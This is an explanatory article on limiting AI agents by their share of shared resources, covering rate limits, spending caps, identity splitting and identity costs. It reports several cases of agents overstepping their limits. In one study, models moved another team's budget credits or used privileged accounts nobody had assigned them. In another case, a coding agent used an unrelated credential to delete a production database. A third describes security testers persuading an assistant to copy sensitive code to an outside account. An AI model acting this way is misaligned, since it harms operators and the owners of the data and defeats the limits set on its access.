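# Capping an AI agent by its share of shared resources

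## What is a share cap, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. It runs code, calls other software, and sometimes spends money or starts other agents, all of which uses resources that other people and programs also need. A share cap limits the fraction of such a resource that one agent, or the actor (the person or organisation) controlling it, may hold or use. The cap is meant to stop one agent from crowding out everyone else and from gathering far more than its task requires. For example, a company might bar any agent from occupying more than 1% of the chips in its computing cluster. A spending limit of 100 dollars a day per agent would instead be an absolute cap, because the amount is fixed regardless of what others use.

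Judging by published designs, most limits operators place on agents today are absolute. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines), gives each agent and each session a set of budgets. These cover tool calls, changes per time window, spending and tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes similar budgets for long tasks, covering tool calls, spending and writes to outside systems. It also describes a central "governor" that enforces global budgets over a group of agents. An operator can set all these limits without knowing how much of the resource exists.

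### The definition and its five choices

A share cap has the form

s = r/R ≤ c

where r is the amount the agent holds or uses, R is the pool (the total of the shared resource), s is the agent's share and c is the cap. The formula is short, but nobody can apply it before settling which resource it covers, whose use counts towards r, what belongs in R, over what window of time to measure, and what happens at the limit.

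The choice of resource to cap matters because agents rely on different resources to be effective. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper in favour of deliberately limited agents, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare two chess programs. One looks up the best move played in positions it has stored, while the other searches ahead from the current position. A cap on computing time would restrain only the searching program, because the lookup program gains from more memory, not more computing time. The paper lists as an open problem whether a designer can restrict one component, such as planning depth, without the agent compensating through other resources.

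A share cap can apply to each agent or to the person or company running it. A 1% cap on each agent would still let a company running ten agents use 10% of a shared resource.

The choice of what to count in R can completely change the result. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips and an agent is limited to 1%. If R counts all installed chips, the agent may use 100. If the owner triples the cluster, the agent may use 300, although nobody has reviewed the agent or decided to trust it with more. Now suppose instead that R counts only the chips in use, and that the original cluster is full, with the agent using 100 chips and other users 9,900. If some of those users leave and the rest use only 4,900 chips, the agent's 100 chips become 2% of the chips in use, and it has breached the cap without doing anything. To comply, it would have to shrink to 49 chips. In general, it may use at most c/(1 − c)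 times what everyone else uses, so if everyone else leaves, it may use nothing. Dividing by installed capacity avoids this problem, but the cap then takes no account of crowding, because 100 chips count as 1% whether or not others are queuing for them.

A share cap allows more uneven use when the share is averaged over a longer period. If an agent may never exceed 1% of a 10,000-chip cluster at any instant, it can use at most 100 chips at a time. If the operator averages over a 30-day month, the agent can use 72,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours available. It could take the whole cluster for 7.2 hours, shutting everyone else out, and still stay within the cap for the month.

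When an agent reaches its cap, the operator can refuse further requests, slow the agent down, or alert a person. Refusal works well when an agent asks for a 101st chip, but it does nothing about the agent whose share rose to 2% because others left, since that agent hasn't requested anything. The operator has to decide separately whether to take chips back from a job that is already running.

### Shares against amounts, holdings against flows

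On a cluster of 10,000 chips, a cap of 1% and a cap of 100 chips are the same rule. They differ once the cluster grows or shrinks, and the better choice then depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent. A share cap suits the concern that one agent will leave too little for other users, because they keep 99% of the cluster whatever its size. If the concern is what an agent could do with 300 chips that it could not do with 100, only a cap on the number of chips addresses it, since a share cap allows the agent more chips whenever the cluster grows.

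Caps also differ in whether they limit a holding (what the agent has at one moment) or a flow (what it uses over a window). An agent that may spend at most 100 dollars a day can still accumulate a large balance if it earns more than it spends, while one that may hold at most 100 dollars can spend and refill that balance many times in a day. A rule can also limit both the speed of a flow and its running total. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a policy essay that argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposes limiting the computation behind any AI model's output to 10^27 operations in total, and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 operations per second. At full permitted speed, a machine would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the total.

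### Why resources are a natural thing to limit

The case for capping an agent's resources, rather than some other feature of it, rests largely on the argument in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's site, illustrates this with a robot built only to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting more of both, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if necessary. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some things are useful steps toward nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) puts this idea in mathematical terms, defining power as the ability to achieve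 a wide range of goals, with money as the everyday example.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a small formal result that supports a limited version of this claim. If an agent is given more plans to choose from, and the old plans remain available, keep their value and cost nothing extra, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, because it can still choose the best old plan. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, has costs, and may provoke responses from other people that wipe out the gain. Resources therefore help with some objectives in some environments, which is a much weaker claim than that every agent will want more of them.

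The most criticised step is from the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. Money would help him with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that fears of catastrophe are justified only if agents can be shown to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the older view. He proves that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but also that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing its final goals, so the first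 result predicts less than it seems to. It predicts more for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power.

A share cap can be useful even if the catastrophic claim is false, as long as agents sometimes take more than they should, for whatever reason. There is some direct evidence that they do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that most versions of the task forbade. One shortcut was to move cloud credits out of another team's budget without the finance department's approval. Another was to submit a computing job under an account with higher privileges that nobody had assigned to the agent. Across all seven tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6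 and GPT-5.5 had none.

When the researchers blocked the approved route, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In the budget task, one model was 500 credits short and transferred 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A cap that stops an agent from finishing its work puts it in much the same position, so a tight cap on one resource may push some agents toward resources that belong to others. The tasks were short and artificial, and the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving the agent an approved way to report that it was blocked cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. This is a reason to give agents a way to ask a person for more when they are refused at the limit.

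### Containment and low impact

Proposals to cap agents have two aims, which people often conflate. The first is containment, which means limiting the damage if the agent goes wrong. The second is low impact, which means keeping the agent's effect small even when nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose an agent redraws a city's bus timetable every night on a 10,000-chip cluster that it shares with the payroll system and the traffic forecasts. One night a bug sends it into a loop and it requests every chip. A 1% cap contains the failure by holding the agent to 100 chips, so the payroll still runs on time. On other nights the agent works as intended, uses perhaps 20 chips, and changes the journeys of several hundred thousand people. The cap doesn't limit that effect, and lowering it to 0.5%, or 50 chips, wouldn't either.

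Even here, the cap contains only damage done through the shared pool. A faulty timetable would also need no more than 20 chips. To contain that kind of harm, operators need limits on the effects of an agent's actions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair large computer networks. Its design limits how many devices or services any single action can affect, requires every action to be reversible, and restricts each agent to an assigned scope, such as particular data centres. It also includes a rate limit, but as one layer among several.

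Another gap is that a budget check can approve a purchase without settling whether the agent may use what it bought. Zhu and Wang (2026) point this out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, noting that agents now acquire credentials, accounts and other agents as well as computing power. A spending cap treats a cheap password and a cheap data file alike. Zhu and Wang's design adds a second authorisation after the purchase. In tests, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but the researchers specified these cases themselves, and an agent may find others.

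### Who proposes shares, and who proposes amounts

Hyland and colleagues make the fullest argument for bounding agents by their resources. They object to building one general model with broad abilities, since it may also become skilled at manipulation or scheming. They would instead divide the work among several narrow agents, each with limited information, tools and computing budget. In their view, every task needs some minimum of each resource, unsafe behaviour becomes possible above some higher level, and a good design keeps each agent between the two. They concede that several resources, each within its limit, might combine to make harm possible, and that the agent coordinating the others could become the all-powerful system they hoped to avoid. Their hard bounds include a fixed computing budget, a permission system and a ban on outside communication. Their soft bounds include computational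 costs and impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward for changing the world beyond what its task needs. None of these bounds is a share of a pool, and their reasoning favours limiting amounts, because if danger begins at a certain quantity of computing power, a fixed share of a growing pool will eventually exceed it.

Government-level proposals also set limits as absolute amounts. *Keep the Future Human* would limit each AI system regardless of what other systems use. It treats computation as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a rough proxy for risk. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a limit modeled on a treaty that caps training computation, but its limit would apply to a measured level of agency.

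Shares appear in two papers from Google DeepMind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine markets in which agents bid for computing power, datasets and priority in the queue on behalf of their users. Each user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, so with 1,000 users, each would get 0.1% of it. This doesn't cap an agent's share of any one resource. An agent that spends everything on chips while others bid for data will end up with far more than 0.1% of the chips. They also accept that more capable agents may bid better and so get more from the same budget.

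The closest proposal to a share cap is in Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues' *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers how general intelligence could emerge from many cooperating agents before any single system has it. The paper recommends ensuring that no agent, coordinating agent, owner or group of agents amasses an "outsized" amount of power and compute within the market. If monitoring detected one agent or group monopolising computing resources, it would trigger rate limits, strict quotas or quarantine, and disproportionate use would carry a charge. The paper gives no value for c. It also recommends triggers that change over time and are hidden from participants, because advanced agents are expected to settle just below any fixed threshold. Such triggers are harder to game, but they also prevent an honest operator from knowing in advance how much its agent may use.

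## What do rate limits and spending caps stop?

Tomašev and colleagues would impose rate limits and quotas on an agent that monopolises computing power. Web services have long used both to keep one customer from overloading a server, and companies now apply them to agents, together with spending caps. Most of these limits are absolute, but like a share cap, they require somebody to measure what an agent uses quickly enough to stop it.

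### Counting requests with a token bucket

A common algorithm for enforcing rate limits is the token bucket. Here a "token" is a permit to make one request, not a piece of text. The limit is defined by two numbers, the refill rate r and the burst size b, which is the most permits the bucket can hold. In the formula for a share, r instead means the amount held.

Suppose the bucket gains r = 2 permits per second, holds at most b = 100, and starts full. Each accepted request uses one permit, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If an agent sends 150 requests at the same instant, the server accepts 100 and refuses 50. After that, it accepts only 2 requests per second, however many the agent sends. If the agent stops for 50 seconds, the bucket fills up again, and a longer pause adds no more permits.

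Over any period of t seconds, the agent can make at most b + rt requests, using the permits already in the bucket and those that arrive. With these numbers, that is 220 requests in a minute, 7,300 in an hour and 172,900 in a day. The burst allowance makes up almost half of the total for a minute but almost none of the total for a day, so b determines how many requests an agent can make at once and r determines how many it can make in the long run. A token bucket keeps no running total, so an agent that stays at 2 requests per second can continue indefinitely.

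Each request also uses one permit from the bucket, whether it asks for one sentence or an analysis of a thousand-page file, although the analysis may take far more computation. Model providers therefore often limit the amount of text per minute as well as the number of requests.

### Proportional sharing

A token bucket gives a user the same allowance whether the service is busy or idle. Proportional sharing instead divides whatever capacity there is, and each user's share is their weight divided by the total weight. If three teams with weights of 1, 1 and 2 share a cluster of 10,000 chips, they get 2,500, 2,500 and 5,000.

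Proportional sharing guarantees each user a minimum share when others are competing, but it usually sets no maximum, because most schedulers count only the users who have work waiting. Suppose three teams with weights of 2, 1 and 1 share 10,000 chips. When the team with weight 2 has no work waiting, the other two get 5,000 chips each, and when one of those also finishes, the last team gets all 10,000. An agent that goes into a loop at three in the morning may therefore meet no limit. The guaranteed minimum is enough to prevent crowding if the scheduler can take chips back when the other teams return, but it does not contain an agent that could cause harm with 10,000 chips.

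The limit holds if the total includes idle users. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents on a person's own computer, in which every action that changes something uses "energy", a unit of account tied to the speed of the hardware. At each tick, every actor receives a fraction of the new energy equal to its share divided by the sum of all actors' shares, including those of idle actors. If four actors have equal shares and the system produces 1,000 units per tick, each gets 250 even when three are idle, and the idle actors' 750 units go unused in that tick. The system lets only humans create agents, so an agent can't collect extra shares by copying itself.

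### Why spending can run past a cap

A server can count a request as it arrives, but the request's cost is harder to control. Ye and Tan (2026) explain in *Agent Contracts* that the cost depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows until the call ends. A monitor that adds up costs after each call can therefore block later calls, but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

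The overshoot grows when an agent makes many calls at once. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap has spent $99.99 and starts 20 calls at the same moment. The total is still below the cap when each call is checked, so all 20 go ahead. At $2 each, they bring the total to about $140. In general, the overshoot can be as large as the number of calls in progress multiplied by the cost of the most expensive one.

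Slow reporting has the same effect on a larger scale. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains that billing data at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which can act when spending reaches a set level, uses the same delayed data, so an agent can overshoot by as much as a day's spending. A share cap on spending would require current figures for everyone else's use as well as the agent's, and a delay in either could make the cap inaccurate.

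The remedy is to reserve the money before the call. The operator works out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and the longest answer allowed, and lets it start only if

spent + reserved + worst case of the new call ≤ cap.

When the call ends, the operator charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. In the example above, none of the 20 calls would have started, because only one cent remained.

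Reserving each call's maximum cost keeps spending under the cap but leaves some of the budget unused. Suppose a call could cost up to 5 dollars but usually costs 2. Under a 100-dollar cap, 20 calls can start together and the 21st has to wait. Those 20 calls will probably cost only 40 dollars, but the other 60 stay reserved until they finish. Once less than 5 dollars remains, the operator must refuse every call, so almost 5 dollars can go unspent. Lowering the maximum answer length would reduce the waste but cut off some answers that needed the space.

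Agents can also abuse reservations. Zhang's system sets energy aside while an action waits for a person's approval, so an agent could keep asking for approvals to lock up energy that other operations need. Zhang lists this as a threat and proposes making each request cost something.

Microsoft has built a version of the worst-case check into TokenOps, a publicly available system that gives each run of an agent its own budget. A run is one task from start to finish, including any other agents it calls on. Before each model call, ordinary software around the agent compares the run's spending with its budget, then allows, changes or refuses the call. At about 80% of the budget, the system switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. If the run reaches the cap, the system refuses every further call until a person restarts it. No language model takes part in these decisions, because Microsoft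 did not want the agent to judge whether it should stop.

An early version had a bug that let two agents spend double their shared cap. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a run with a budget of 2 dollars, but each kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend 4 dollars while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger. By default, though, each process still reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after the call, which is faster but allows a small overshoot between processes. The strict setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay.

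### Do capped agents still finish the job?

Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other reviewing it, and ran each problem twice. In the limited version, the pair had 50,000 text tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular updates on how much they had left. The other version had no token limit and allowed up to six rounds. The limited pair used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461 against 34,606) and solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0%. With only 70 problems, that difference could be chance, but the limits may also have lowered the success rate.

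The trial changed the cap, the number of rounds and the agents' information all at once, so we can't tell which change reduced token use. The cap probably did little in a typical run, because even the unlimited runs averaged well under 50,000 tokens. It is useful for cutting off the rare run that goes very wrong. The unlimited runs had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, so at least one must have used more than 100,000.

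A hard limit works whether or not the agent cooperates, but a budget stated in the prompt is a soft limit that the agent may ignore. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight budgets in their prompts.

In Microsoft's 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Part of that rise comes from how success is defined, since a run without controls counts as a failure if it completes its task but overspends. Microsoft acknowledges that the system can't detect wrong answers, so a run may stay within budget and produce nothing useful.

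### Fast loops, slow loops and rented servers

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes a well-known runaway agent of 2026, and Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An agent at a financial company was reconciling errors in the company's accounts when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

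Those figures work out to at least 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.33 each. If the loop had run at that pace for exactly an hour, different limits would have had these effects.

| Limit | When it starts to bind | Spending within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, burst of 100, refill of 2 per second | after about 46 seconds | about $24,000 |
| Token bucket, burst of 20, refill of 10 per minute | after about 5 seconds | about $2,100 |
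| $500 cap, checked before each call | after 36 seconds | $500 |
| $500 cap, using figures 10 minutes old | after nearly 11 minutes | about $8,800 |
| Alert based on day-old billing data | the next day | about $50,000 |

The looser token bucket only halves the bill, because it still allows 2 requests per second at over 3 dollars each. A cap on total spending reduces the bill much more, but only if the total is up to date. A share cap at the model provider might not have helped at all, because four calls a second would be a tiny fraction of a large provider's traffic.

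A spending cap can stop loops that are too slow to trigger a rate limit. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before the team received a bill for 47,000 dollars. That is nearly as much as the accounting agent spent, but the loop averaged only 178 dollars an hour. At 3.33 dollars a call, it would have made less than one call a minute, which either token bucket in the table would have allowed indefinitely. A 500-dollar cap on the run would have stopped it in under three hours.

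Some resources keep costing money without any further calls. InfoQ reports that an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, then duplicated the servers by repeating its setup instructions. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The hobbyists estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

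A rate limit would have made little difference, because renting a server takes one request and the charges then build up until somebody shuts it down. The operator needed a cap on what the agent held. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends rules that stop an agent from starting expensive servers. AWS records a server start within minutes, and InfoQ also recommends sending alerts at that point as well as when the charge appears.

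### Hard limits and alerts at the cloud providers

For years, the usual protection against a surprise bill was a soft limit, where the provider sends an email alert but keeps charging. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that this no longer works, because an agent can spend thousands of dollars while its owner sleeps. He wants providers to cut off service at the limit unless the customer has deliberately removed the cap.

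A hard spending cap on the account limits losses from stolen credentials as well as from a faulty agent. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally 10 to 15 dollars a month was charged 14,000 dollars for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports losses above 100,000 dollars in a single day at some companies.

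Both of these cloud companies introduced hard limits in 2026. Google Cloud launched Spend Caps in July. According to its documentation, *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap limits what a customer spends on one service in one project per calendar month. Four services are eligible: two for using AI models and two for running customers' programs. *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026), a test by the Google Cloud reseller G-gen, reports that once spending reaches 100% of the cap, the system blocks new requests until someone lifts the cap by hand. FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-07-30* (2026) notes that the caps act on estimated costs, which arrive sooner than final bills.

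AWS followed on 16 September. According to its announcement, which Willison quotes, customers can set a monthly limit for a project, and AWS pauses the project for the rest of the month when it reaches the limit. At the time, AWS was offering this to a limited number of customers. The software company Torii reports that OpenAI had hard caps on its API, removed them earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

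A monthly cap can still let a runaway agent spend the whole month's budget quickly. A company that expects to spend 100 dollars a day might set its cap at 3,000 dollars a month. The accounting agent, at more than 800 dollars a minute, would have spent that in under four minutes, and the service would then have stayed off until the company raised the cap or the month ended. Microsoft makes a similar criticism of monthly budgets and adds that they don't show which run spent the money. A daily cap or a cap on each run would reduce the possible loss.

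Google's list of eligible services also leaves out ordinary rented servers, which the DN42 agent overspent on at AWS. Each provider sees only its own charges. Torii points out that Google can cap what a team spends on Gemini but doesn't know what the same team spends on Claude. A company that wants to limit an agent's total spending, or its share of the company's budget, has to add up the figures itself.

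The main objection to hard caps is that they turn a billing problem into an outage. Willison expects most businesses to prefer error messages to a surprise bill of 10,000 dollars. That seems right for an experimental project, but less so for a shop on its busiest day or a service that patients depend on. A hard cap also lets an attacker who can make the agent spend money use up its budget and shut the service down. TokenOps reduces this risk by moving to cheaper models before it halts a run. An operator could also set a lower limit for each agent, so that one agent reaching its cap doesn't stop the rest of the project.

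### What one permitted call can do

Rate limits and spending caps work against harm that builds up call by call, such as loops, large bills and overloaded servers. At 2 requests per second, an agent that wrongly deletes a million customer records one at a time would need almost six days, which gives somebody a good chance of noticing. But the same limit would not stop an agent that can delete the whole table with one command, because that takes only one request.

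Something close to this happened to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, according to the security company Aviatrix, a coding agent had a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. It found an unrelated credential and used it to send a deletion command to the company's cloud host. Within nine seconds, PocketOS lost its entire production database and all the backups. No plausible rate limit or budget would have blocked the deletion, because it took only one command and cost almost nothing.

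Deletions like this appear to be more common than runaway bills among known failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, examined 137 incidents in which AI systems caused real damage. Its chart lists 69 cases of deleted data or code and 10 of financial harm, but its text gives 65 and 19. On either count, deletions outnumber financial losses by more than three to one. The true ratio may be lower, because a company can hide an embarrassing bill more easily than the loss of its customers' data.

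An agent can also be used to steal data while staying well within its budget. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was helping with an authorised security exercise. They gave it a credential for an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and it copied the company's sensitive code there. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, and the assistant already had permission to read the code. Restricting which GitHub accounts the assistant could send code to would have prevented the theft, whereas a lower request limit would at most have slowed the copying.

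## Does a per-agent cap hold when one actor runs many agents?

Most of the budgets and rate limits described so far apply to one agent, one account or one run, so anyone who controls several agents gets several allowances. Identity splitting, also called a Sybil strategy, means spreading one actor's activity over many agents or accounts so that each stays under its limit. It is not always deceptive. A company that runs a separate agent for each of its 40 departments gets the same 40 allowances as someone who opens 40 accounts to get around a limit.

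### Equal limits, unequal actors

Suppose N agents share a resource and each may use the same amount, k. If they all use their full allowance, they use Nk in total. An actor that runs m of the agents gets mk, so its share is

mk / Nk = m/N.

If one actor runs 40 of 100 agents and each agent is capped at 1% of a resource, the actor can take 40% of it while every agent complies. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) proves with simple arithmetic that an actor running m of N agents can take a share of m/N, which can come as close to 100% as the actor likes because nothing limits m. The actor's share of actual use can be higher than m/N. If its 40 agents use their full allowance and the other 60 use only half of theirs, the actor accounts for 40 of the 70 units used, or 57%.

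The effect of adding agents depends on how the operator sets the limit. If the operator divides the resource equally among all registered agents, adding 20 agents raises the actor's share from 40% (40 of 100 agents) to 50% (60 of 120) and shrinks everyone else's allowance by a sixth. If each agent may use a fixed 1%, the actor can claim 60%, and the limits add up to 120% of the resource. If all agents claim their full limits, the operator has to refuse some requests, and under first come, first served, it will refuse the latest ones.

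Fernandez compares rules applied to each agent with rules applied to each actor. One per-agent rule, a simple token bucket, serves requests in order of arrival until each agent has used up its quota. The other serves the agents in turn. One per-actor rule gives each actor a single quota that all its agents share. Another divides an actor's weight among its agents, so that 40 agents under one actor together count as much as a single agent under another. In a simulation where one of three actors ran eight of the twelve agents, both per-agent rules gave that actor 66.7% of the resource. The per-actor quota held it to 33.3%, even when the actor ran 16 agents.

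The simulation used a correct list of who ran which agent, so it tested only the arithmetic, not how the quota would work with a false list. Because the quota is a share of capacity, the actor can still account for more than a third of actual use when the others use less than their quotas.

### Knowing who runs which agent

Fernandez assumes the set of agents is fixed and that the operator knows which actor controls each one. If someone registers 40 agents under 40 names, the operator sees 40 actors and gives each a quota. The m/N formula then applies again, with registered names in place of agents. An operator can count accounts under common control together, as market regulators do, but must first find out which accounts those are.

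Even an honest actor may not know how many agents it has. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, describes an incident involving several AI systems and asks how many AI actors took part. Some of the systems might count as 18 separate agents, because each has its own tasks and memory. Agents built on different companies' models might count as one if they act closely enough together. Agents can also copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law might need. "Thin" identity ties every action to a human principal, while "thick" identity sorts AI systems into distinct units that persist over time and have stable goals.

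To enforce a per-actor cap, the operator only needs to trace each request to a person or company. It can then add up the requests without deciding whether they came from one agent or 18. A per-agent cap requires the operator to decide how many agents there are, and the actor benefits from a higher count.

The article proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity that can hold property and make contracts, and that humans own and AI systems run. It would give every action an owner. A cap would still have to add up resource use across all A-corps with the same owner, or the owner could get another allowance by founding another A-corp.

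### Two cases of limits per account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three AI laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, but more than 5 million per laboratory. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have restricted an account with average use, though it could have stopped part of the traffic if some accounts used far more.

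In the second case, arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

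The rise doesn't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Doubling in two years is growth of about 3% a month, which would have brought October's total to about 41,500. But months vary, and without the cap the total might have been 45,000 or 41,000. The cap affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers, and their submissions could have fallen while everyone else's rose.

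Still, a cap of two papers a month per submitter does not limit the total, which can grow as new submitters arrive. If everyone obeyed the cap, October's papers came from at least 21,076 people. And if arXiv counts only the person who uploads a paper, a team of five authors can submit ten a month by taking turns.

### What an extra identity costs

An operator that can't tell who controls which accounts can try to make each one expensive. Splitting pays whenever an extra account costs less than its allowance is worth. Many services therefore require a phone number for each account, but one number can often verify several. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much cheaper this makes splitting. Suppose a phone number costs p and supports up to q accounts, and each account costs a further a. Then g accounts cost

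p × ⌈g/q⌉ + a × g,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If a number costs 1 dollar and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents, 100 accounts cost 30 dollars. An operator that assumed one number per account would have expected 110 dollars.

Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification and found that estimates made account by account overstate the true cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite earlier measurements at Google, where 58% of abusive accounts were tied to phone numbers that supported five or more accounts. They propose limiting how many accounts one number can support. This would not affect a person with one account, but it would inconvenience a family that shares a phone.

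Loosening such a limit can make attacks much cheaper. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, runs on volunteers' servers, called relays. It raised its limit on relays per internet address from two to eight. In the researchers' model, this cut the cost of gaining a quarter of the network's directories for hidden services by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

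How long an identity lasts matters as well as its initial price. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) compares resources that an actor can buy once and reuse, such as capital or hardware, with resources it must supply again each period. Suppose an actor wants 100 identities for 12 months. If each requires a refundable deposit, the actor pays 100 deposits once and keeps the identities indefinitely. If each requires a person to pass a live check every month, the actor needs 1,200 checks. It needs all 1,200 only if nobody can resell or share the result of a check and software can't pass one. The last condition is hard to meet when the applicants may be AI agents.

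### Limits that do not depend on the number of identities

Some designs don't need to know which identities belong together. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents a payment system for markets in which anyone can register an agent. The system limits how much honest agents can lose to a group of dishonest ones. Each agent states how much it will trust particular other agents with, and these amounts form a network.

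Suppose A and C are honest, and each trusts B with up to 10 dollars. B then creates four more identities, which trust one another with 1,000 dollars each. Any payment from A or C to one of these identities must pass through a link into B's group, and those links can carry at most 20 dollars in total. A and C therefore have no more than 20 dollars at risk at any moment, however many identities B creates. In general, honest agents never have more at risk than the total capacity of their links into the dishonest group.

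Before each payment, the system looks for chains of links with enough spare capacity and reserves that capacity. If the buyer reports good service, the system frees the capacity and adds a direct link to the seller worth the amount of the payment. If the buyer reports bad service, it permanently removes the reserved capacity. In a test with 10,000 fake identities, two policies based on reputation scores authorised 10,000 times as much as they did with one identity, while AgentValve's exposure did not change. The reputation policies had no ceiling, so the test's design determined the size of that gap.

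The guarantee assumes that the network starts from a set of honest agents and that honest buyers report on each payment before a deadline. The limit also applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the system frees the capacity, and the group can take another 20 dollars. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that good reports enlarge the links, so a group can behave well first and cheat later.

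The protection also restricts honest newcomers. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of the sampled payments were larger than the links could carry, and only half of the payments went through even at the loosest settings tested. Nearly all payments went through in denser artificial networks.

AgentValve contains a group by limiting what the group can take from others. It does not limit the group's share of a market or a computing cluster. But earlier systems used the same idea to limit spam and fake votes, and a cluster's operator could adapt it by giving existing users a limited allowance to vouch for newcomers.

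Another approach is to limit a ratio that splitting cannot improve. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) studies cryptocurrency futures exchanges, where a trader's position can be worth many times the trader's own money in the account, or equity. Leverage is the value of the position divided by the equity. When traders on one side of the market run out of money and nobody will take over their positions, the exchange forces traders on the other side to reduce theirs, which is called auto-deleveraging. The paper's rule reduces positions in the accounts with the highest leverage first, until every affected account has the same leverage.

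Suppose a trader has a position of 100 dollars and equity of 20, for a leverage of 5. If the common level is 4, the trader may keep a position of 80 and loses 20. Now suppose the trader splits the account in advance. One part has a position of 70 and equity of 10, for a leverage of 7, and the other has a position of 30 and equity of 10, for a leverage of 3. At the same level, the first part must shrink to 40 and the second is untouched, so the trader loses 30 instead of 20. An even split would leave the loss at 20.

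No split can do better than this. The original account's leverage is the equity-weighted average of the parts' leverages, so at least one part must be at least as leveraged as the original. The common level may shift, because the exchange has to cut a fixed total. If the split accounts must give up more, the exchange can stop at a higher level, and every other trader loses less. Since the total is fixed, the trader who split the account must lose at least as much as before.

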